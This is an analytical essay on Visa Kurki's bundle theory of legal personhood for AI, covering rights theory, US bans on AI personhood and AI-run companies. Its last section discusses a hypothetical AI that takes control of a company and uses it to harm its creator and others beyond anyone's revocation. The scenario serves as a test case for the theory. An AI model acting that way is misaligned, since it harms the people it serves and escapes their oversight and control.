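# Visa Kurki on Legal Personhood for AI: Value, Responsibility and Commerce

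## What does Kurki mean by a legal person?

A legal person is, roughly, someone or something that the law treats as a participant in its own right, able to own things, sue, and be party to contracts. Western legal systems recognise two main kinds: natural persons, who are human beings from birth onwards, and artificial persons, such as companies and states. Legal theorists paid the notion little attention for much of the twentieth century. Interest has revived as activists, courts and legislators have asked whether chimpanzees, rivers and artificial intelligences might also be legal persons.

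Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, came to that debate with a theory of what legal personhood is. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2019) replaces the definition that most lawyers learn with a more complicated one. The book's sixth chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, applies the new definition to AI.

Kurki offers a structure for other people's arguments about whether to make AIs legal persons, without taking a side. He also uses AI to criticise the usual definition of a legal person. He assumes that "strong" AI will arrive sooner or later, by which he means an entity that can act like a human being in legally relevant respects, such as owning and contracting. For most of his purposes, it doesn't matter whether such a system consciously experiences signing a contract. Its business partners can sensibly contract with it if they can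 count on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it signed.

### The usual definition and its trouble with rights

Kurki calls the usual definition of a legal person the Orthodox View. It is a family of definitions, and *Legal Personhood* (2023), a short introduction to the subject, sets out the main ones. Under the Rights-or-Duties version, anything that holds a single legal right or bears a single legal duty is a legal person. The Rights-and-Duties version requires both. A New York appeal court relied on this second version in 2014 when it refused to extend personhood to a chimpanzee because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Babies cannot bear them either, so this version seems to exclude them too.

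Continental lawyers mostly prefer the Capacity-for-Rights version, on which legal personhood first makes an entity eligible for rights, which it may then be given. Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, points to the Czech Civil Code, which defines legal personhood as the capacity to have rights and obligations. The 2019 book also discusses a variant that defines personhood as the capacity to enter legal relations of any kind. The jurist Hans Kelsen went further and identified the person with the rights and duties themselves, treating the human being as a concept of biology rather than law.

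Understanding Kurki's objections requires a little of the theory of rights. Jane has only a liberty to look into her neighbour's garden, so the neighbour does her no wrong by putting up a tall fence. A claim-right comes with a duty that someone else owes to the right-holder. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a claim-right to be paid, but philosophers disagree about why. Will theorists think it is because he controls Maria's duty and can insist on payment or release her from it, while interest theorists think it is because her duty serves his interests.

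On the interest theory, dogs have rights because laws against cruelty impose duties on people that serve dogs' interests, but lawyers class dogs as nonpersons. Slaves in the antebellum American South raise the same difficulty on either theory. The law protected them in some ways, and they could appeal against criminal convictions, which looks like a right even to a will theorist. Yet lawyers usually class them as nonpersons too. In an earlier chapter, *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki adds that foetuses have rights on the interest theory, because certain abortions are restricted, while infants have none on the will theory.

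Kurki calls this the discrepancy problem. Three claims cannot all be true: that holding a right makes one a legal person, that one of the modern theories of rights is correct, and that lawyers sort persons from nonpersons roughly as they should. Kurki rejects the first. Someone else might instead reject the modern theories of rights. In *Shaving Ockham*, a 2021 review of the book, the legal scholar Raffael Fasel remarks that continental lawyers seldom accept that animals hold rights merely because human duties benefit them. For lawyers who don't accept this, the contradiction does not arise, at least for animals.

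Kurki argues against defining legal personhood as the mere capacity for rights. He thinks the idea of such a capacity is useful only in private law, where people acquire rights by dealing with one another. A legislature that wants to protect somebody from murder simply forbids killing them, and first announcing that they "can hold rights within criminal law" would add nothing. He also imagines a woman, Solveig, who may sign contracts and own property, but whom anyone may beat or kill with impunity. It would be strange to call her a legal person, even though she has the capacity for rights.

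The 2019 chapter applies the argument to machines. Kurki imagines a legislature that comes to believe humanoid household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty. If the robots matter for their own sake, the interest theory gives them rights, which already makes them legal persons under the Orthodox View, even though people still own them. Kurki would rather not call them legal persons until nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

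### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki models his alternative, the Bundle Theory, on a well-known account of ownership. An owner can typically use a thing, lend it, sell it and exclude others from it, but can lack one of these powers and still be the owner. Kurki thinks personhood also consists of separable elements, which he calls incidents. Ordinary adults and companies hold all or nearly all of them. The table follows his 2023 list and includes his two examples, the infant Mari and Solveig, who is now an ordinary adult with the usual protections.

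| Group | Incident | In Kurki's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, substantive | Strong protection of life, liberty and body | Mari has it from birth |
| Passive, substantive | Benefiting from special rights, which arise from particular dealings such as contracts | A representative can make a contract in Mari's name |
| Passive, substantive | Owning property | Mari can own a house |
| Passive, substantive | Freedom from ownership by others | Nobody can own Mari |
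| Passive, remedy | Standing before courts and officials | Her representative can sue in her name |
| Passive, remedy | Capacity to suffer harm that the law recognises | Whoever injures her may owe her compensation |
| Passive, remedy | Victim status in criminal law | A grave enough injury makes her the victim of a crime |
| Active, competences | Managing the other incidents without a representative | Solveig decides which contracts to sign; Mari cannot |
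| Active, onerous | Legal responsibility in criminal law, tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) and elsewhere | Solveig answers for what she does; Mari does not |

The passive incidents require nothing of their holder, so an infant can have all of them. The active incidents require some understanding of the law. A legal competence, for instance, is the power to change legal relations by one's own decision, and nobody can exercise it without some idea of what a contract is for.

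Kurki sets no minimum number of incidents that a legal person must hold. On Folková's reading, he argues in his 2019 book that the incidents belong together because, in Western societies, they function only in combination. Property, for example, would be of little use to an owner whom no court would hear. There are many intermediate cases in which an entity holds some incidents but not the full set. Some US states allow people to leave money in trust for a pet, and Kurki suggests that such a pet may already hold one significant incident, property, while lacking most of the others. He also thinks that allowing for degrees of personhood explains history better, for example the slow progress of women towards full personhood, which an all-or-nothing test can hardly describe.

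Kurki defines a legal thing as whatever someone can own. A being can be neither a legal person nor a legal thing. Medieval England and Sweden, for example, stripped outlaws of their rights but did not make them anyone's property. A being can also be partly a person and partly a thing.

Lawyers use "legal person" both for the being that has the status and for the set of rights and duties held under its name. Kurki keeps the phrase for the being and calls the set a legal platform, a distinction that matters a good deal for AI. Mary has had a platform since birth, under the name "Mary". If she founds a one-woman company, she gets another, "Mary Inc.". Each platform has a name, and its rights and duties are connected, so Mary can lose her house because of a contract she signed. Platforms are also partly separate from each other. The creditors of Mary Inc. normally cannot reach her private assets,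 although her private creditors may reach the company, because she owns it. She can also sell Mary Inc. whenever she likes.

Kurki denies that Mary's one-person company is a legal person, because no new being appeared when she registered it. The company is a second platform for Mary. A company with many members is different because it pursues a collective project that belongs to no single member. So running a company doesn't necessarily make an AI a legal person, and much depends on how separate the AI's platform is from its owner's.

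### A robot on the pavement

Virginia lets small delivery robots travel on its pavements. Under the Virginia Code, a robot using a pavement or pedestrian crossing has the same "rights and responsibilities" as a pedestrian. The West Virginia Code's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* similarly give the machines a pedestrian's "rights and duties". The philosopher David Gunkel takes Virginia's wording literally and concludes that the legislature has granted rights and responsibilities to robots.

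If Gunkel is right, the Rights-or-Duties version makes these robots legal persons. On the Bundle Theory they are far from being legal persons, because they lack virtually all the incidents. Kurki supposes that a driver who crushed one would have to compensate its owner or a similar party, not the robot. Other parts of the statute also place liability on someone other than the robot. The operator must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, and subsection F, which appears in FindLaw's *Virginia Code Title 46.2*, makes anyone who uses the device for crime criminally liable.

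Kurki doubts that the robots hold rights. He borrows Kelsen's idea that legislators often write in shorthand. On this reading, Virginia referred to its existing rules for pedestrians to avoid repeating the pavement rules for robots. The state's traffic law also affords "rights and privileges" to electric bicycles, and few people would conclude from this that the bicycles hold rights. Another section of the Virginia Code gives a pedestrian's rights and duties to the *person* riding a bicycle on the pavement. A delivery robot has no rider for the law to name, which may be the only reason the wording differs.

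The shorthand reading does, however, weaken the example somewhat, because an orthodox lawyer can adopt it too, deny that the robots have any rights, and so deny that they are persons. The Bundle Theory lets us reach the answer without first settling the dispute about rights.

### Is the theory more complicated than it needs to be?

Kurki does not claim that his account is simple. In 2019 he appealed to Ockham's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation, and pointed out that it applies only when other things are equal. Fasel uses the razor against him. Kurki had treated two leading animal-rights lawyers, Steven Wise and Gary Francione, as adherents of the Orthodox View, which Fasel argues is uncharitable. Both lawyers accept that existing animal-welfare laws can be described as giving animals thin legal rights. They connect personhood with something comparable to human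 rights, which they say animals lack.

From this Fasel derives what he calls the Fundamental Rights View, on which a legal person is whoever holds fundamental legal rights. These rights protect basic interests, other people's interests cannot easily override them, and the holder or a representative can enforce them in court. The view fits Kurki's own test cases quite well. Born human beings have such rights, while animals and foetuses generally do not, and slaves did not. Companies have at least some, such as the right to property. Children may have a different set from adults, because the view does not require everyone to have the same rights. If all this is correct, it is unclear why the nine incidents are needed.

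In 2023 Kurki cited the proposal as an attempt to rescue the simplicity of the Orthodox View. He conceded that the Orthodox View is easier to explain, that it draws relatively clear lines whereas his own theory has "fuzzy boundaries", and that it suits the languages of continental law, in which the usual term for a legal person often means "subject of rights". As a compromise, he proposed calling anything that holds legal rights or duties a "legal subject" and keeping "legal person" for the fuller status. Fasel had already objected that this conflicts with established usage, since continental lawyers largely treat the two terms as synonyms.

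Fasel writes about animals, leaves the rest of the book to other reviewers, and expressly sets duties aside, so his formula covers only some of the questions about AI. It would work well enough for an AI that could suffer, since the issue would be whether the AI should have something like human rights. It fits badly if a legislature wants an AI to pay for the damage it causes, which is a matter of duties, or if a bank wants an AI to sign contracts, which is a matter of competences. Neither need involve the AI's basic interests, if it has any. An AI trading on its own account would resemble a company far more than a chimpanzee, and companies already fit the formula poorly. Kurki observes that in Europe, to generalise greatly, companies fall outside fundamental-rights law, yet they are standard examples of legal persons.

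Fasel's other suggestion, which bears more directly on AI, is that there may be no single legal personhood, only several overlapping kinds in different fields of law. He cites a 2020 ruling on a citizens' initiative on rights for primates, in which the Swiss Federal Supreme Court found that the Civil Code's definition of a person does not apply throughout Swiss law. On this approach, an AI could be a person for the purposes of contract law and nothing else. Kurki's incidents describe that arrangement well, but it is then less clear what we learn by also asking whether the AI is a legal person without qualification. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, complains that Kurki's book never explains what we need the concept of legal personhood for. Kurki reports, but does not take up, the philosopher Benjamin Sachs's view that we can feasibly argue about who should have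 legal personhood only incident by incident.

Sylwia Wojtczak, a legal scholar at the University of Lodz, accepts the "general spirit" of Kurki's theory, though not all its details, in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity* (2021). The theory appeals to her because a lawmaker could give an AI only those competences, claim-rights and duties that prove useful and safe. For instance, she and a colleague propose that copyright law recognise an AI as the author of its creative products, with a narrow set of personal rights and perhaps some conditional property rights. Unlike Kurki, she treats legal subjectivity and legal personhood as the same thing. More importantly, she thinks an entity qualifies through its presence in social life, and she rejects sentience and reason as criteria, whereas Kurki reserves purely passive personhood for beings that matter for their own sake.

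### Three contexts for AI

Because Kurki divides legal personhood into incidents, the question of whether AIs should be legal persons also divides into separate questions. Kurki distinguishes three contexts in which people ask it. The ultimate-value context concerns whether an AI matters for its own sake and so deserves some of the protections that a child has. Fundamental protections matter most here, though perhaps every other incident could become relevant. The responsibility context concerns who answers for harm. The main incident here is onerous legal personhood, but to be liable in tort an AI would also need to own property, since otherwise it could not pay damages. In the commercial context, AIs buy, sell and make deals, for which they would need special rights, ownership and legal competences.

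These three are closer to settings than to justifications for giving AIs the status, and people can have quite different reasons within one setting. The 2023 book makes this plainer with a distinction from Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, observes that advocates of AI personality typically argue in instrumental terms and compare AIs with companies. As Kurki explains the distinction, an intrinsic reason is that the entity deserves the status or is otherwise entitled to it, and every other reason is instrumental. An instrumental reason may still be a moral one. A utilitarian would think the law morally bound to recognise AI persons if that produced the best results overall, whatever the AIs deserved.

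The ultimate-value context more or less coincides with intrinsic reasons. Kurki notes that it hardly appears in Chesterman's two motives, which are to have someone to blame when things go wrong and someone to reward when they go right. Both kinds of reason occur in the other two contexts. One might give an AI the copyright in a picture because the AI made it and has a moral claim to recognition, or because doing so is good for business. One might hold a robot responsible because it deserves blame, or even because the practice would help it develop into a moral agent. More often, the proposal to hold a robot responsible is meant to fill a gap where a machine has done harm and no human can fairly take the blame.

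## Could an AI be a legal person for its own sake?

An infant is a legal person although it cannot sign a contract or answer for a wrong. The ultimate-value context concerns whether an AI could have a similar status because it matters for its own sake. Kurki discusses this in little more than a page of *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*. He assumes that some AI is of ultimate value. We can then owe duties to that AI, whereas we can only have duties concerning an ordinary machine, such as a duty not to damage a neighbour's car. Anyone who is owed a duty holds a matching claim-right, so the AI can hold claim-rights. Since the passive incidents of legal personhood work through claim-rights, Kurki concludes that the AI can be a passive legal person.

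A legislature or court would still have to give the AI these incidents. Kurki separates the question of who *can* be a legal person from the question of who *should* be one, and the argument concerns only the first. If the AI could make contracts and manage property, the law might add active incidents. If it could do neither, its status would be purely passive, like that of an infant or a comatose patient. Kurki thinks only an AI of ultimate value could be a person in this way. To be a legal person, any other AI would have to bear legal duties or exercise legal competences, although it might then hold claim-rights as the administrator of a project that humans had defined.

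The argument needs the interest theory of rights or something close to it, because on the will theory an AI with the abilities of an infant would hold no rights. But the argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Kurki leaves to moral philosophy. He cites the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, who argued in 2010 that robots should be slaves, but also the philosophers John Basl, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza as examples of the many who expect that we will at some point owe duties to robots or other AIs. He doesn't judge between them. He considers the moral debate complex but its legal implications straightforward once someone has settled it.

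Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, calls the slavery essay early work. She now argues that nobody can build an artefact that is "peer to a human", and that giving any artefact legal personhood would therefore damage justice and democracy. This doesn't quite answer Kurki's premise, because a being can matter for its own sake without being anyone's peer, as infants and arguably dogs do. Bryson's point about justice and democracy is better read as a reason to withhold legal personhood, and it could apply even to an AI capable of holding it.

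### What a Robot Welfare Act would and would not do

Under Kurki's imaginary Robot Welfare Act, household robots of ultimate value would have a right against gratuitous cruelty, but their owners could still sell them, lend them out and switch them off. He thinks the robots would probably become legal persons if the law banned owning them and protected them so strongly that shutting one down counted as attempted homicide. They would not need to own property, make contracts or bear legal responsibility.

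On this account, it matters whether the legislature is right that the robots feel pain. If they feel nothing, and nothing else gives them ultimate value, the Act gives them no rights, however the legislature words it. The Act would then resemble a ban on defacing monuments, which creates duties that concern the monuments but are owed to someone else.

### Can a legislature make anything a person?

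Kurki denies for the same reason that idols and rivers are legal persons, whatever a legislature or court declares. They are not of ultimate value, so in his view they cannot hold claim-rights. This is a bold claim because New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as a person and Indian courts have long treated Hindu idols as persons. His most extreme example is a sip of coffee, which a parliament could declare a legal person by statute even though nobody could owe it anything.

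Kurki calls the opposite position the Anything-Goes View and takes David Gunkel and Jordan Wales as its representatives in the debate about AI. His article *Can nature hold rights?* traces the idea to the jurist John Salmond and quotes Natalie Stoljar, who holds that legal persons are "stipulated as such or defined into existence". The legal personhood of companies seems to support this view. If the law can make something invisible and intangible a person, it is hard to see why it could not do the same for a river.

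Kurki replies that a company can hold claim-rights because it is a shared project of human beings, which a river is not. He also suspects his opponents of confusing two meanings of "legal person", the being and the platform. A legislature can create a new platform, call it "the River" and attach property to it, but human guardians then operate the platform and the river itself holds nothing. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) take a similar view of rivers and idols in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*. For them, the person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, and a court that makes an idol a person is really appointing caretakers who can sue on its behalf.

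Critics have disputed this limit. Siltala, who defends legal conventionalism, thinks lawyers should look at the particular rights and duties that legislation and court decisions allocate, rather than at whether an entity has the status of a person. The legal philosopher Paweł Banaś objects to the source of the limit. In *Why cannot anything be a legal person?* (2021), he argues that Kurki's theory ultimately grounds both persons and platforms in facts that are not social. That should trouble legal positivists, who think that law depends on social facts such as enactments and rulings. Banaś would prefer pragmatic limits. In *Ontology of Legal Personhood* (2025), he complains that Kurki never states the exact condition that a legal person must meet, beyond being able to hold claim-rights and perform acts. He also sketches an alternative in which personhood is a human artefact that a community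 may give to anything, for any purpose.

Kurki would probably accept that his limit is not a social fact. He criticises Gunkel for treating "can robots hold rights?" as a factual question, separate from whether they should, and insists that it is already a moral question. On this view, however, a judge cannot tell from a statute granting personhood to an AI whether it has created a person, because that depends on a moral dispute that no court is equipped to settle.

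The coffee example doesn't help Kurki much either. Making it a person would serve no purpose, so Banaś's pragmatic limit also excludes it. The river is a harder case for Kurki, because its status does serve a purpose, and officials can apply the law without asking whether the river matters for its own sake. It is hard to think of a lawsuit that would be decided differently if we redescribed the arrangement as a platform that guardians operate.

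His distinction is more useful before a law is passed. Suppose a company persuades a legislature to give its chatbot a right not to be switched off, and the chatbot has no experiences and no other claim to ultimate value. On the Anything-Goes View, the chatbot now has a right, and there is little more to say. On Kurki's view, nobody owes the chatbot anything, so we have reason to ask whose interests the new duty serves, and they are probably the company's. Siltala and Banaś therefore seem to have the better account of how lawyers can describe existing law, while Kurki gives legislators a better test of whether a passive status for AIs would protect anyone.

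### The American bans

Several American states have passed laws to prevent AIs from becoming legal persons. Matthew Liebman, a law professor who works on animal rights, recounts how the first two bans came about in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Idaho's governor signed the first in March 2022. The original bill covered "animals" and "inanimate objects", and its sponsor had to revise it, apparently because human beings are animals and companies are arguably inanimate objects. The final text provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", along with "environmental elements". It preserves the status of companies and municipalities but does not define personhood.

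Utah followed in 2024. Under the Utah Code, no governmental entity, including the courts and the Legislature, may grant or recognise legal personhood for an AI. The ban also covers land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. Utah does define legal personhood, as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" under state law, or those of another kind of person, such as a company. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged the law in court. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), it argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

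Newer bills focus on AI. Tennessee House Republicans explained theirs in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), pointing to companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. As filed, the bill excluded AI, software and machines from the terms "person", "life" and "natural person". The bill became law in April 2026. The enacted version's official caption, given in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), mentions only "person" as the Tennessee Code uses the word.

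Alexander and Caviola (2026) report that legislators in 12 states had introduced such bills between 2022 and September 2026, and that four states had enacted bans by then: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota may not belong on this list. Liebman points out that its legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

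Bans on AI personhood, such as those in Idaho and Utah, might stop a state from passing a Robot Welfare Act, depending on what makes something a legal person. This is an inference from Kurki's 2019 theory, which predates the bans, and not his own argument. On the Rights-or-Duties version of the Orthodox View, a single right makes its holder a legal person, so a welfare act for robots of ultimate value would grant them personhood and the bans would forbid it. On the Rights-and-Duties version there is no conflict, because the act imposes no duties on the robots. On the Bundle Theory there is also no conflict, because protection from cruelty is far too little to make anyone a person. The bans would still block the much stronger protections that Kurki thinks would make robots persons.

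Utah's definition leaves this open, since "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" could mean the whole set or anything in it. But the legislative debates that Liebman reports support the Bundle Theory's answer. The Utah ban also covers animals, and Representative Norm Thurston, who supported it, said the state already had ways to ensure that people treat animals humanely. Senator Michael Kennedy thought the Legislature could give the Great Salt Lake substantive rights without making it a person. If a single right were enough for personhood, the ban would call the state's animal-cruelty laws into question, which its supporters evidently did not want.

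Liebman concludes that the Idaho and Utah statutes conflict with both theories and that legal personhood has no stable meaning. He has good evidence of confusion, since the sponsor of Utah's bill, Walt Brooks, said that it identified personhood with being human "and that's it", even though companies are legal persons in Utah. But on the narrower question of a welfare law, Thurston and Kennedy reasoned much as Kurki does.

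Tennessee's law raises less difficulty because it controls the meaning of only one word in the state's code, and a welfare act could protect AIs by name without calling them persons. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would go further than any of the four enacted laws by declaring AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. Alexander and Caviola report similar clauses in Ohio and Wisconsin. A welfare act based on the suffering of robots would contradict such a declaration on any theory of personhood. The state could still forbid cruelty to robots on other grounds, much as early American laws against animal cruelty were often meant to protect public morality and owners' property.

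If Kurki is right that a statute cannot give ultimate value to a river, a statute cannot take it away from an AI either. A state can still refuse to protect a being that could hold rights, as the slave states did. Because a later legislature could repeal any of these bans on AI personhood, Alexander and Caviola expect them mainly to affect judges, who might otherwise have recognised AI persons through case law.

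### An argument from coherence

Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, wrote that survey with the social scientist Lucius Caviola. She had already defended a fuller status for some future AIs in the 2025 paper with Simon and Pinard. The three judge legal classifications by how coherent they would keep the law, meaning free of contradictions and ad hoc rules, and they deliberately avoid assuming that AIs will be sentient or have moral status. People may one day want to marry their companion robots, leave them an inheritance or emancipate them, and nobody can legally do these things with an object.

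Alexander and colleagues compare three options. The law could keep treating every AI as an object. It could create fictional persons associated with AIs, modelled on companies, whose rights the state can take away when policy requires. Or it could recognise certain AIs as non-fictional persons with what the United Nations calls a legal identity. For human beings, legal identity brings rights that no state may revoke, such as the rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour the third option, but only for hypothetical systems with sufficiently human-like capabilities. They think present systems, including large language models, should remain objects.

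Kurki would agree that a cruelty law doesn't create a person, but the two accounts differ on other points. Alexander and colleagues treat fictional and non-fictional personhood as mutually exclusive and deny that an AI could start with the first and move to the second. They expect hybrids to fail, citing slavery, which treated people as persons in some respects and objects in others. Kurki uses the same history to show that personhood comes in degrees. The history fits both positions, since an arrangement can exist for centuries and still be incoherent. But slavery isn't enough to make the case against hybrids, because it was above all a wrong done to the slaves, and a partial status for a machine that cannot suffer would wrong nobody in that way.

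Alexander and colleagues also list Kurki's chapter among works in a literature that sometimes conflates key legal distinctions. This seems a little unfair, because he separates beings that matter for their own sake from entities that hold rights through a human project. His category of passive personhood also fits infants better. The 2025 paper equates having a welfare with "patiency" and legal personhood with agency, but a newborn has a welfare and little agency.

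The paper also doesn't entirely avoid the moral question. It says that if AIs are non-fictional persons, their rights depend on what they deserve as the kinds of beings they already are. A court might decide, for the sake of coherence, that it needs some consistent status for a companion robot. But to decide whether the robot deserves a right to life that no government can revoke, the court would need to know whether the robot matters for its own sake, which is the premise Kurki left to philosophers.

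## Can an AI own property, make contracts and run a company in its own right?

Most of *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* concerns the commercial context, where Kurki thinks his theory has most to offer. The reasons for making an AI a legal person in this context may be purely instrumental, such as economic efficiency or the allocation of risk, so a legislature that wants AIs to trade doesn't first have to decide whether they matter for their own sake.

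The AI would have to be able to make contracts, and Kurki thinks reliable behaviour is enough for that. If an AI agrees to deliver a hundred tonnes of copper in March, the buyer can predict that it will obtain the copper by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. Kurki allows that a morally binding contract might require real mental states, but he is certain that a legal contract does not.

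### Tool, representative or person?

Writers on AI and commerce usually consider three options, which are to treat an AI as its owner's tool, like a word processor, as a representative who acts on the owner's behalf, or as a legal person. The choice affects who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Suppose a programming error causes an AI to omit an important clause from a contract. If the AI is a tool, the contract most likely stands, although the owner might be able to sue the programmer. If the AI is a representative and has exceeded its authority, the contract may not be valid. An owner might prefer the AI to be a representative if, for example, it learns from contracts the owner did not object to and wrongly infers that the owner will not object to another. Kurki cites Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote a book on the law of artificial agents, for this example.

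Kurki thinks these three choices are too few, because they merge separateness (whose assets are at stake) with independency (who controls the decisions). In countries where minors can own property, a teenager's savings belong to her, and her father's creditors normally cannot touch them. But her father, as her guardian, can control how she spends them. Her legal platform, the set of rights and duties under her name, is separate from his, but she is not independent.

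The 2019 chapter gives each dimension three levels:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness (S) | S1, unity: the AI works entirely within its owner's platform | S2, partial separation: the AI controls a platform that is partly separate, and the owner can revoke it | S3, total separation: the AI's platform is completely separate and nobody can revoke it |
| Independency (I) | I1, assimilation: the law treats whatever the AI does as the act of its owner or operator | I2, dependency: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards | I3, independency: the AI exercises its competences without supervision |

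Separateness depends on how debts are divided and whether anyone can revoke the arrangement. Two platforms are totally separate only if creditors of either platform can never recover from the other and the arrangement is permanent.

### From trading software to a company with no members

Investment banks use software that buys and sells shares too fast for people to approve each trade. Kurki places this software at S1 and I1, the levels he uses to translate "tool". It has no funds of its own, and every trade it makes binds the bank, even a foolish one. Technical autonomy therefore doesn't move a system up either scale.

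If the bank made the software its representative, some unauthorised trades would no longer bind the bank, which puts the arrangement at I2. Suppose the bank authorises an AI to buy only bonds, but the AI buys copper. If the seller can claim compensation from the AI itself, the AI must own something to pay with, so its separateness is at S2. Without such a claim, the AI can remain at S1.

The next step is to give the AI a company, using a method Kurki borrows from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern without vouching for its accuracy as American law. A contract can make an obligation depend on almost anything, such as the temperature on a given day or the behaviour of a dog, and Bayern argues that this includes the output of an algorithm. American law also lets the owners of a limited liability company, if they all agree, reorganise it as they like and even abolish its board. They could therefore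 sign an agreement under which the company takes whatever legal actions an AI determines.

A bank might set up such a subsidiary to reduce its risk, since it would not be liable for the subsidiary's debts. Kurki places the subsidiary at S2. The subsidiary is at I2 if a board can cancel large trades afterwards, and at I3 if the bank gives up all interference in individual trades. Either way, the bank can still end the whole arrangement.

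Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master allowed a slave to manage and do business with. The master owned whatever the slave acquired, owed the slave's creditors no more than the fund was worth, and could take the fund back at will. Managing a *peculium* did not make the slave a free participant in Roman law, and Kurki thinks running a subsidiary would not make an AI a legal person either. The AI would have some features of personhood, but the subsidiary would really be an extension of the bank.

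This answer is hard to reach on the Orthodox View. The AI could decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, which gives it a right on the will theory, assuming that AIs can hold such rights. The subsidiary's limited liability also gives it duties distinct from the bank's. On the Bundle Theory, it matters much more that someone owns the arrangement and can withdraw all of the AI's powers at once. A single member normally cannot revoke a company with many members, which gives Kurki a further reason to count such companies as legal persons. If several people owned the AI's company, the company might be a legal person, but the AI would only be something like its chief executive.

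Bayern's most radical proposal is a company with no owners. The Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute for American states, lets a company exist for up to ninety days without members, for instance after its only owner dies. Bayern contends that founders can waive this limit. The sole founder of an AI-run company could then withdraw and leave it running forever. This arrangement would be S3 and I3, and Kurki accepts that the AI would be a legal person if the law allowed it. He argues that a slave who gained permanent control of a company in the same way would also become a legal person, though a peculiar one. Her legal name might be "Mary Inc.", she could not marry, and it would be unclear what happened to the company when she died.

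Kurki doesn't discuss the consumer agents of 2026, which shop for people through their existing accounts, but we can place them in his table. If an agent orders shoes with its user's card and the law treats the order as the user's own, the agent is at S1 and I1, like the bank's software. It has no legal personhood, even if it negotiates better than many people can. A spending limit of $200 doesn't make it separate, because the $200 still belongs to the user. The agent would reach I2 if the user could escape the purchase because it had exceeded her instructions. Her ordinary right to return the shoes isn't enough, since she would have that right if she had ordered them herself.

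### Who is owed Elisabeth's $5,000?

A company with no members raises a difficulty for Kurki's theory of rights. He normally holds that only beings with ultimate value can have claim-rights, but he makes an exception for companies because they are projects that human beings share. An AI that runs a memberless company neither has ultimate value nor is a shared human project. Yet if it cannot hold claim-rights, its customers do not seem to owe it the money they agreed to pay.

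Kurki's solution starts with a hypothetical foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. Even if every board member is bored by the manuscript and has no personal stake in its survival, each has an interest *as an administrator* in doing the job without interference. Such interests pass to each new administrator along with the duties and powers of the post. If a single AI replaced the board, we could ascribe the same interests to it, even if it had no personal interests. These interests would derive from the people who once thought the manuscript worth preserving.

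Kurki then extends the argument to business with the example of an unpopular property tycoon who owns land in the Blackacre District. The tycoon wants to invest there to raise the land's value, but nobody will deal with him. He creates AI Inc., gives it a large sum of money and the purpose of promoting economic activity in the district, and uses Bayern's method to make it independent of him, under the control of an AI. Elisabeth makes a contract with AI Inc. and owes it $5,000. If she doesn't pay, the tycoon may lose a little, but so may every other landowner in the district. Non-payment would directly harm only AI Inc.'s goals. Kurki concludes that she owes the money to AI Inc. and not to the tycoon, and that the AI holds the claim as the administrator of AI Inc.

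This is a persuasive account of why the tycoon cannot sue for the money, but it is less clear that the account makes the AI the right-holder. In Kurki's own version of the foundation, a better AI replaces the old one every five years under the rules, and the old one then loses its claim-rights. If AI Inc. had the same rule, Elisabeth would owe her $5,000 to one holder in December and to another in January, although nobody had transferred the debt. Most lawyers would find it simpler to say that she owes AI Inc. throughout. Kurki can reply that the debt stays on the same platform while its administrator changes. But then Elisabeth and a court need to know only about the platform, and the claim that the AI is the person adds rather little.

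### A company that has lost its purpose

Kurki's hardest case is an AI that gains control of a company and, perhaps because of a programming error, uses it in a way that harms the AI's creator and everyone else. The company no longer serves any human project, but nobody revokes the arrangement and courts continue to enforce the AI's contracts. Kurki thinks we should still classify the AI as a legal person with claim-rights, although the legal system would probably be making a moral error by protecting it.

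This is hard to reconcile with his view that idols cannot be legal persons because they lack ultimate value. The runaway AI lacks it too, and the human purpose that was supposed to replace it no longer exists. Kurki gives two reasons for treating the cases differently. First, an idol has human administrators to whom we can attribute its platform, whereas the AI's company has no board or members left. Second, contract law would make little sense if some contractual duties were owed to nobody.

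The first reason shows only that no other candidate is left, and the AI may still be unsuitable. If an idol's administrators all died, Kurki would presumably not conclude that the idol had become a person. The second reason is better, but it makes the AI's claim-rights depend on what courts do, which is much closer to his critics' legal conventionalism than his treatment of idols and rivers would suggest. If courts can make an AI a right-holder by enforcing its contracts, even where there is neither ultimate value nor a human project, a defender of idols can ask why the long practice of Indian courts cannot do the same for idols.

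Kurki could respond that an AI can act and an idol cannot. He already holds that an AI without ultimate value can be a legal person through legal duties or competences. The runaway AI still signs contracts and adjusts its behaviour to them, so it could be an *active* legal person. To explain why it also has claim-rights, he would have to accept that pursuing goals is enough to have them, whether or not the goals matter to anyone. That condition would exclude idols, rivers and sips of coffee, and it fits his remark that Elisabeth's default would thwart AI Inc.'s goals. But it would be a new condition, and claim-rights would no longer depend on ultimate value or a human project.

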